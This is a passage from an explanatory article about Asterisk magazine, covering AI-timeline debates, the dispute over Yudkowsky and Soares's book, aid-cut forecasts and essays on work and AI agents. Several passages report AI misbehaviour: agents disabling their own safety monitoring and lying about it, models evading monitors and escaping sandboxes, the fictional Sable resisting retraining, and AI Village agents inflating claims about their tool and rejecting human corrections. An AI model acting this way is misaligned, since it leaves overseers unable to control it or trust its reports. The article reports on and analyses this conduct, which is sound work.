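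- Records from inside AI companies show staff deferring to AI across broad areas, including team leadership and large purchases.
- In cybersecurity, the balance shifts towards attackers as models improve. This would convince him that there may be a level of capability at which to brake.

Cotra gives no such list. She proposes most of the tests and he says how much each would change his mind, so it is much clearer what would refute his view than hers. She does say she hopes for a world where every job needs huge amounts of its own data, because harms would then show up first in small forms.

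In the autumn of 2026, METR, Barnes's group, where Cotra now works, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

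Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must speed up research labour to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, she raises her estimate of the present speed-up in labour to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally estimate about 12. She calls her figure very uncertain, and she had not seen the redacted evidence either. She says that simply extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within a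 year.

This is close to the world Cotra feared, but it only partly meets Narayanan's fourth test. He was asked about deference to AI throughout a company, while METR's published finding is about the pace of research. His speed limit should also matter least in AI research, where much of the feedback comes from code and in-house experiments. He still holds to his claim about the rest of the economy, which remains unresolved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace. They reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended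 research. That is compatible with METR's finding, because agents that cannot do good research alone may still make researchers much faster.

Personal assistants also arrived within Narayanan's deadline. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. But Narayanan's test was whether assistants would work well enough for him to want one, and this list of abilities doesn't settle that.

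### Common ground, for a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, is the best-known rival to the normal-technology view. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had checked experts' AI forecasts for Asterisk in 2023. The AI Futures Project then disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the speed limit, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground was hard to find.

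Two months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with three of the AI 2027 authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a July workshop whose participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Collier edited the essay, and Asterisk published it on its Substack.

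The agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The five authors agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Both camps can accept this because it leaves them to disagree only about when and how strong AGI will come. They agree more substantively on policy, where all five say that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI self-improvement inside a company.

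They still disagree about how AI would get there. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI needs a feedback loop with the real world and won't come from a lab, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 argues that automated research could produce strong AGI. The paper also predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment indispensable. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls.

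There is already some evidence on several of the shared forecasts. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on all the standard benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. That forecast looks good, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Mowshowitz (2026) recorded in *AI #196* that by late November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. More than two years before its date, the forecast can now be defended only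 by arguing that mathematics is not science or that Alpoge's part means Claude did not work independently.

The authors also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than when they published the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

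Five days after METR's assessment came out, the project sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is very close to what the joint essay calls strong AGI, so within a year one side has mostly stopped supporting the shared forecast for 2029. They attribute the change mainly to METR. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

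Such a large miss is a reason to distrust the old model, and some reason to be careful with the new dates, which come partly from filtering that model's runs to match METR's estimate. Strong AGI has not arrived, and neither camp has been proved right yet. But the two camps no longer share a picture of the next few years, and that shared picture was what made the essay notable.

### Collier against MIRI

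Collier joined the argument herself in September 2025 with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. He first meant it to build superintelligence, but soon shifted its focus to the dangers of superintelligence.

MIRI has traditionally argued that an AI that is good at AI research will improve itself, get better at improving itself, and eventually surpass all of humanity. Its values will be a distorted version of those its makers tried to give it, and keeping people alive will not be the best way to achieve its goals. MIRI concludes that extinction is the default outcome and that the only safe course is not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024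 without international monitoring.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier says that she too worries about superintelligence, but she objects to the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She starts with its claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Yudkowsky and Soares reason that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier replies that their argument assumes present systems differ so much from superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing. A gap that large would require a fast takeoff. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one shot.

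Yet by her count, fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction and is never defended. She does not find fast takeoff obvious. AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has already spent years there.

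Collier then says the authors use facts about current AI only when those facts help their case. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so the systems will have alien values. One example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that the authors leave out how rare such outbursts had become by the time ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. They also rely on today's AI as evidence that superintelligence is coming but, as she reads them, believe that research on today's AI cannot make superintelligence safe.

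Collier's last criticism is that nothing has changed Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have uncontrollable values, when he still expected programmers to build it by hand. The book answers five objections to the claim that AI would kill everyone, including that people might make good pets or trading partners, and all five date from 2008 or earlier. Collier advises readers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, where she says they will at least find the real argument.

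Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied within days in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms 2025). He argues that the book's case does not rest on an intelligence explosion. The book's fictional takeover, he says, deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until it has already disempowered humanity. He also denies that predictable progress rules out an explosion, since *AI 2027* extrapolated existing trends and arrived at one.

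His second point is that people would get only one attempt at controlling an AI strong enough to take over. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers detect too late for a second try. What engineers already know about spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, catching a weak AI in a failed takeover would teach people something, but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

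Collier revised the review, so some of the sentences that Harms quotes are no longer in it. In the first version, Collier called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the current version, Collier refers to fast takeoff instead, and adds that Yudkowsky, responding to the earlier version, denied that his arguments depend on it.

Collier replied in the comments under Harms's post, conceding that she had chosen "the most extreme formulation" and that it was not accurate. She still held that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, because the book claims that present plans will necessarily fail, not just that they might. She would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The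 book's scenario relies on bioengineering, and the biologists she had asked thought such work would need many slow experiments. AIs might therefore surpass human experts for a long time without being able to seize control, and what people and other AIs did in that period would matter.

Collier cited Sable, the AI in the book's story, as evidence of a discontinuity, saying that it wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. One commenter objected that she had misread the story. Sable's predecessors had already thought about avoiding retraining, and human engineers had built the private reasoning notation that Collier said Sable developed itself. The commenter argued that the technical advances behind Sable were about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier accepted that she should have been more precise about the notation, but pointed to a later passage where Sable's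 thoughts drift into something like a different language. She also said that no earlier model in the story could make itself smarter during training. Another commenter thought her error mattered little, since the story still has a jump in ability that breaks the developers' oversight tools.

Matthew Barnett took the defense of gradualism further than Collier had. He expects successive generations of AI to gain control gradually, rather than a single system to take over, much as genetically enhanced people might come to run companies and governments. He thinks developers could correct each generation's faults in the next. A critic replied that humanity could pass the point of no return during such a process without any warning.

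A remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which another commenter quoted by way of MacAskill, separates two claims that both sides had conflated. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Harms is right about the first claim, provided that some AI eventually becomes able to take over. Continuous progress does not imply that people would get more than one try at aligning that AI, though Collier's revised review still says it does. Collier is right about the second claim, in that earlier lessons could improve the odds and the book would have to show that they will fall short before it could claim certainty. Harms accepted much of this and agreed that the book fails to show that doom is certain.

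Her other charges are weaker. Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares fill the book with examples from current systems and call the researchers who study models' inner workings heroes, so they do think people can learn from those systems. The fact that a conclusion has lasted since 2008 does not make it wrong if the argument for it never depended on how people build AI. METR's findings are a problem for both sides, because a steady doubling of pace is more gradual than the overnight jump in the Sable story but leaves less time for the learning that gradualists count on.

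Evidence from 2026 also weakens the case for Collier's confidence in current safety techniques. She had written that they do a "reasonably good job" of preventing behaviour like Sydney's, and in the comments she suggested that companies could fix most known misbehaviour with a little work. But the newer failures are harder to spot than Sydney's angry outbursts. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes were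 also more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. Collier had agreed in the review that techniques from 2023 might not work on more capable, autonomous systems, and her caution has held up better than her reassurance. Still, researchers found these problems in systems that cannot take over the world, which is the kind of early warning gradualists hope for.

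## The writing fellowship and the turn to a Bay Area magazine, 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, a few months before Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares, Asterisk's editors set up a course for new writers on AI. People had published a great deal about AI over the previous two years, but the editors found much of it "shallow or insular or both". They heard better conversations in person, at AI hubs and coworking spaces. AI policy organisations also kept asking the editors for advice on hiring writers, and the editors usually had nobody to recommend. In its funding proposal, Asterisk said it would look for people who already knew a subject such as hardware, technical safety or China but were uncomfortable writing in public.

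*AI Blogging Fellowship*, Asterisk's call for applications, offered 15 places. Each fellow would write three blog posts between 24 August and 6 October, working remotely for about 10 hours a week. Fellows would discuss drafts in weekly workshops and get help from the editors and a full-time writing coach. The mentors included Scott Alexander, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dean Ball of the White House science office, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. The stipend was $1,000, or roughly $17 an hour. The editors particularly wanted detailed accounts of how people in different fields really use AI, and writers who could explain one AI camp to another.

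They asked for $70,000 on Manifund, a site where donors publicly fund charitable projects, and Asterisk set a minimum of $40,000. Avital Morris, a researcher who had taught writing to graduate students, would receive $40,000 to develop and run the course over ten weeks. The other $30,000 was for stipends, though 15 stipends of $1,000 total only $15,000.

Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the editors' earlier programmes, and they could have asked it again. They said they wanted more varied donors, especially for work on AI, so that neither they nor the fellows would seem too close to any one organisation or perspective. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered to fund the whole course. Nanda's offer made the course less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it came from the same community. Chen praised Asterisk as one of the biggest successes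 in public communication around EA and the rationalist community.

More than 900 people applied, according to the editors' posts as quoted in Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, a directory entry for the fellowship's newsletter. That is about 60 for each planned place. The editors had modelled their course on one run by Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of human progress. Roots of Progress' *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) reports that the organisation chose 42 fellows from nearly 400 applicants for its fourth course. Many people clearly wanted to write about AI, though some of Asterisk's applicants may not have been very serious, since the application took less than 20 minutes.

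Asterisk introduced the fellows on 4 September. They lived in places from Hawaii to Dubai and planned to write about law, the military, development economics, biosecurity, robotics and space, among other subjects. What came of the course is unclear. About three months later, Reletter listed four issues of the newsletter meant for fellows' posts: a placeholder, the call, a post about the applications and the introductions. The fellows may well have published on their own blogs, which was the course's main purpose. The editors called the group their "first" cohort, but there is no public sign of a second.

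### Writing outside AI

Most of what Asterisk publishes has nothing to do with AI. In *Salt, Sugar, Water, Zinc*, one of its early historical essays, the journalist Matt Reynolds asks why oral rehydration therapy took so long to discover. The therapy is a drink of water, salt and sugar that replaces the fluid people lose to diarrhoea. It has saved millions of lives, and anyone can make it at home in minutes. Doctors had been willing to try other treatments. During the cholera pandemic of 1832, for example, one surgeon recommended rubbing patients with a mixture that included wine, mustard, garlic and crushed beetle.

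Doctors in South Asia experimented with oral treatments throughout the twentieth century, and researchers found that the gut absorbs more water when it gets sugar and salt together. But according to Harvard Magazine (2024), nobody had worked out the right proportions, and few physicians believed severely dehydrated patients could drink enough. Without a good theory of absorption, a doctor whose mixture failed could not tell how to adjust it. In the late 1960s, Richard Cash and his colleagues found a mixture that worked and began the first successful clinical trial. Getting the mixture into homes took another campaign, which used comics, a famous actress and door-to-door teaching.

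In May 2025 the magazine returned to global health with a set of forecasts. The Trump administration had largely dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and the editors asked forecasters how many more people would die because of cuts to five of its programmes. They published these estimates in Asterisk's *Forecast Series*:

| Programme | Forecaster | Extra deaths in one year | Extra deaths over five years |
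|---|---|---|---|
| HIV (PEPFAR) | Jared Leibowich | 257,000 to 772,000 | 1.01 to 2.95 million (over four years) |
| Tuberculosis | Kati Conen | 98,000 to 184,000 | 900,000 to 2.5 million |
| Severe acute malnutrition | Lauren Gilbert and Anna Gordon | 79,000 to 89,000 | 300,000 to 338,000 |
| Malaria | Bruce Tsai | 43,000 to 90,000 | 250,000 to 410,000 |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | Erin Braid | 5,850 | 26,930 |

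The editors' totals are 483,000 to 1.14 million deaths in the first year and 1.48 to 6.24 million over five years. The lower five-year total seems to be a mistake. The low estimates in the table add up to about 2.49 million, and to 1.48 million only without HIV, the largest programme. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together also assumes that all the forecasters would err in the same direction.

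Readers could not tell how large a cut the forecasts assumed. The editors had commissioned them when American aid seemed likely to fall to almost nothing, but the government restored some of it before publication. When Asterisk posted the series on the EA Forum, one commenter guessed that the restored money for medicines would reduce the predicted HIV and malaria deaths by more than 80%. The malaria forecaster replied that he had already allowed for restored funding and help from other donors. Without those allowances, his one-year range would have been 130,000 to 270,000 deaths, about three times as high. The editors warned that the forecasters had used somewhat different methods and assumptions, which makes the total hard to interpret.

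The Center for Global Development (2025) published a comparable estimate that December. It multiplied the dollars cut by the lives saved per dollar, at an average cost per life of $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. Based on money actually spent, it estimated about 510,000 deaths for the year compared with 2023, and about a million compared with 2024. Both figures fall within Asterisk's one-year range. But they cover a different set of programmes, and Asterisk's editors had cited the Center's figures for the size of the cuts, so the agreement does not independently confirm Asterisk's estimate.

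Nobody has counted the deaths caused by the cuts. The Center reported rising deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia and from malaria in northern Cameroon, and had little doubt that many people had died because of the cuts. But the American malaria programme's website was down, there was no recent monitoring data on HIV treatment, and the Center called any estimate of the total "guesswork". Leibowich could check his monkeypox forecast against an official count within months, but there is no official count of these deaths.

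Asterisk also kept up EA's interest in animals that few others worry about. In the spring of 2025, one reader shared two of its essays, *Yes, Shrimp Matter* and *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, on the EA Forum's *Asterisk* page. Advocates for such animals usually argue that even a modest chance that they suffer should count for a lot, because people farm so many of them. One objection is that an animal may avoid injury without feeling anything, and another is that large enough numbers can make almost any speculative concern look urgent. Asterisk chose committed advocates to write about the subject. According to the biographies in Asterisk's *Contributors*, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, who wrote the shrimp essay, left finance and co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, and Bob Fischer, the philosopher who wrote the insect essay, sits on the boards of two organisations concerned with insects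 and related animals.

### From effective altruism to the Bay Area

In 2022 the EA Forum page described Asterisk as a quarterly journal of ideas related to effective altruism. By 2025 the magazine's Manifund profile promised writing that was "scope-sensitive", an effective altruist term for caring about problems in proportion to their size. On Asterisk's *About* page, the editors now describe the little magazine of the Bay Area as "the little magazine of the world, a few years in advance". They want to put the region's scenes and subcultures in conversation with one another and with everyone else. They also boast that no other magazine has published both Aella, a sexologist, and Lyman Stone, a demographer.

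The editors do not mention effective altruism on the page, nor did they on the contents page of the first issue. The main change is that they now introduce the magazine by where it comes from. They still say they value clear thinking and "knowing what we don't know", which is close to what Collier asked for in 2022.

They give no reason for the new description, but the magazine's interest in California is older. In July 2024 Asterisk devoted much of its sixth issue to the state, with articles on a planned new city in Solano County, Berkeley's fight against the soda industry and a scheme to desalinate the Salton Sea. Nadia Asparouhova, now the magazine's publisher, wrote in that issue about meditation among Californian technologists. The editors' wish to avoid being tied to one perspective may also have played a part, but they expressed that wish when discussing funding, and mainly in relation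 to AI.

The magazine is still close to the effective altruism movement. Five contributors' biographies list Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, as their employer, although some of these may be out of date. One of the five is Lauren Gilbert, who worked on the malnutrition forecast. Collier still announces new issues on the EA Forum. Her post about the first issue got 275 points and her post about issue 13, in March 2026, got 13, but a new magazine naturally attracts more interest than its thirteenth issue.

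Angela Chen, who lives in New York, is now managing editor, a job Jake Eaton held before her. The magazine publishes four themed print issues a year. Recent themes include communities, the weird, books, science and work, and the editors have been commissioning pieces on secrets for winter 2027. They also run shorter pieces on a blog called Dagger. Readers can subscribe to the print edition or buy it from the 19 shops listed in Asterisk's *Stockists*, nine of which are in California. Many people have asked why the website looks like Anthropic's Claude, and the editors explain on the About page that the resemblance is a coincidence and that Asterisk's design came first.

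### AI in the issue on work

The AI issue of 2023 was largely about whether AI would be dangerous and how to control it. Asterisk's *All Work and No Play* (2026), which introduces issue 15, leaves economic models "to the experts" and focuses on what is happening to specific jobs in specific places. A builder explains what the trades are really like, since most people who recommend them as a refuge from AI have office jobs. Other writers cover India's IT workers and the anxiety behind China's apparent enthusiasm for AI. Dylan Matthews, who works at Coefficient Giving, writes about two brothers who invented an automated cotton picker. Several pieces have little to do with AI, including one on the wives of evangelical pastors.

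In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich watches AI agents try to work together in the AI Village, where a research group called AI Digest gives them shared goals, their own virtual computers and a group chat. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and had grown to 27 running for eight. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it summarises when the file gets too long. After enough summaries only the conclusions are left, so an agent may believe it checked something but have no record of its doubts.

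Other agents can then build on the mistake. In a project to reduce poverty, the agents made a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

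The agents sometimes held to what the group had agreed on despite the evidence, even when people corrected them. In one game, a secret die roll made some agents saboteurs, who had to hide a reference to an egg in shared code. DeepSeek's model read a coded egg message into GPT-5's untidy indentation, and the agents voted GPT-5 out. Another time, agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up, and when people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. The agents also struggled to tell when a task was finished. A plan for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes to include time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard.

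Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of these problems, but argues that many arise from the agents working as a group and will need better ways of organising it. The Village is weak evidence for the second claim. As she says, it is not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show whether the same agents would have done better alone. Several of the models in her examples are also old by the standards of late 2026. She has firmer support from an experiment in which agents heard others argue for false claims about checkable facts and later remembered those claims as true.

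In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier writes about what people will do if AI takes over all economically necessary work. The economist Alex Imas and others expect relationships to become the main source of jobs and meaning, and Collier fears they are right. She looks at three groups whose members got their standing from relationships instead of work.

The first is the court of Louis XIV, where the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life arguing over matters such as who could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. The second is a circle of rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s who raised money for operas and hospitals. About a third of them disliked the work, and few cared much whether it achieved anything. The third is the Italian American West End of Boston in the late 1950s, where men worked just enough to support long evenings with relatives and friends. Life there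 was warm but very conformist, and boys might bully another boy for doing too well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents could not organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

Collier concludes that people can live without work but not without the respect of their peers. Paid work lets them earn that respect from strangers through what they do, so they depend less on family and connections. She cites surveys in which about 85% of Americans are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs, and oral histories in which workers valued skill and recognition and hated condescension. She also borrows Adam Smith's idea that friendship became freer once people no longer needed friends to survive.

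Her examples show that a life built on relationships can be narrow, but they are weaker evidence that a lack of paid work makes it so. The West Enders had jobs, and their poverty and the hostile institutions around them gave them good reasons to rely on one another. The courtiers inherited a centuries-old system of rank, and Collier herself says modern society would start from a much better place. People can also win strangers' respect through unpaid pursuits such as sport or amateur science. The Midwestern women are her best answer to this, because they had the money and time to pursue almost anything and mostly chose activities that kept their social circle intact. But they were one small group who had grown up expecting never to work, and people who lost their jobs to AI would have very different habits.
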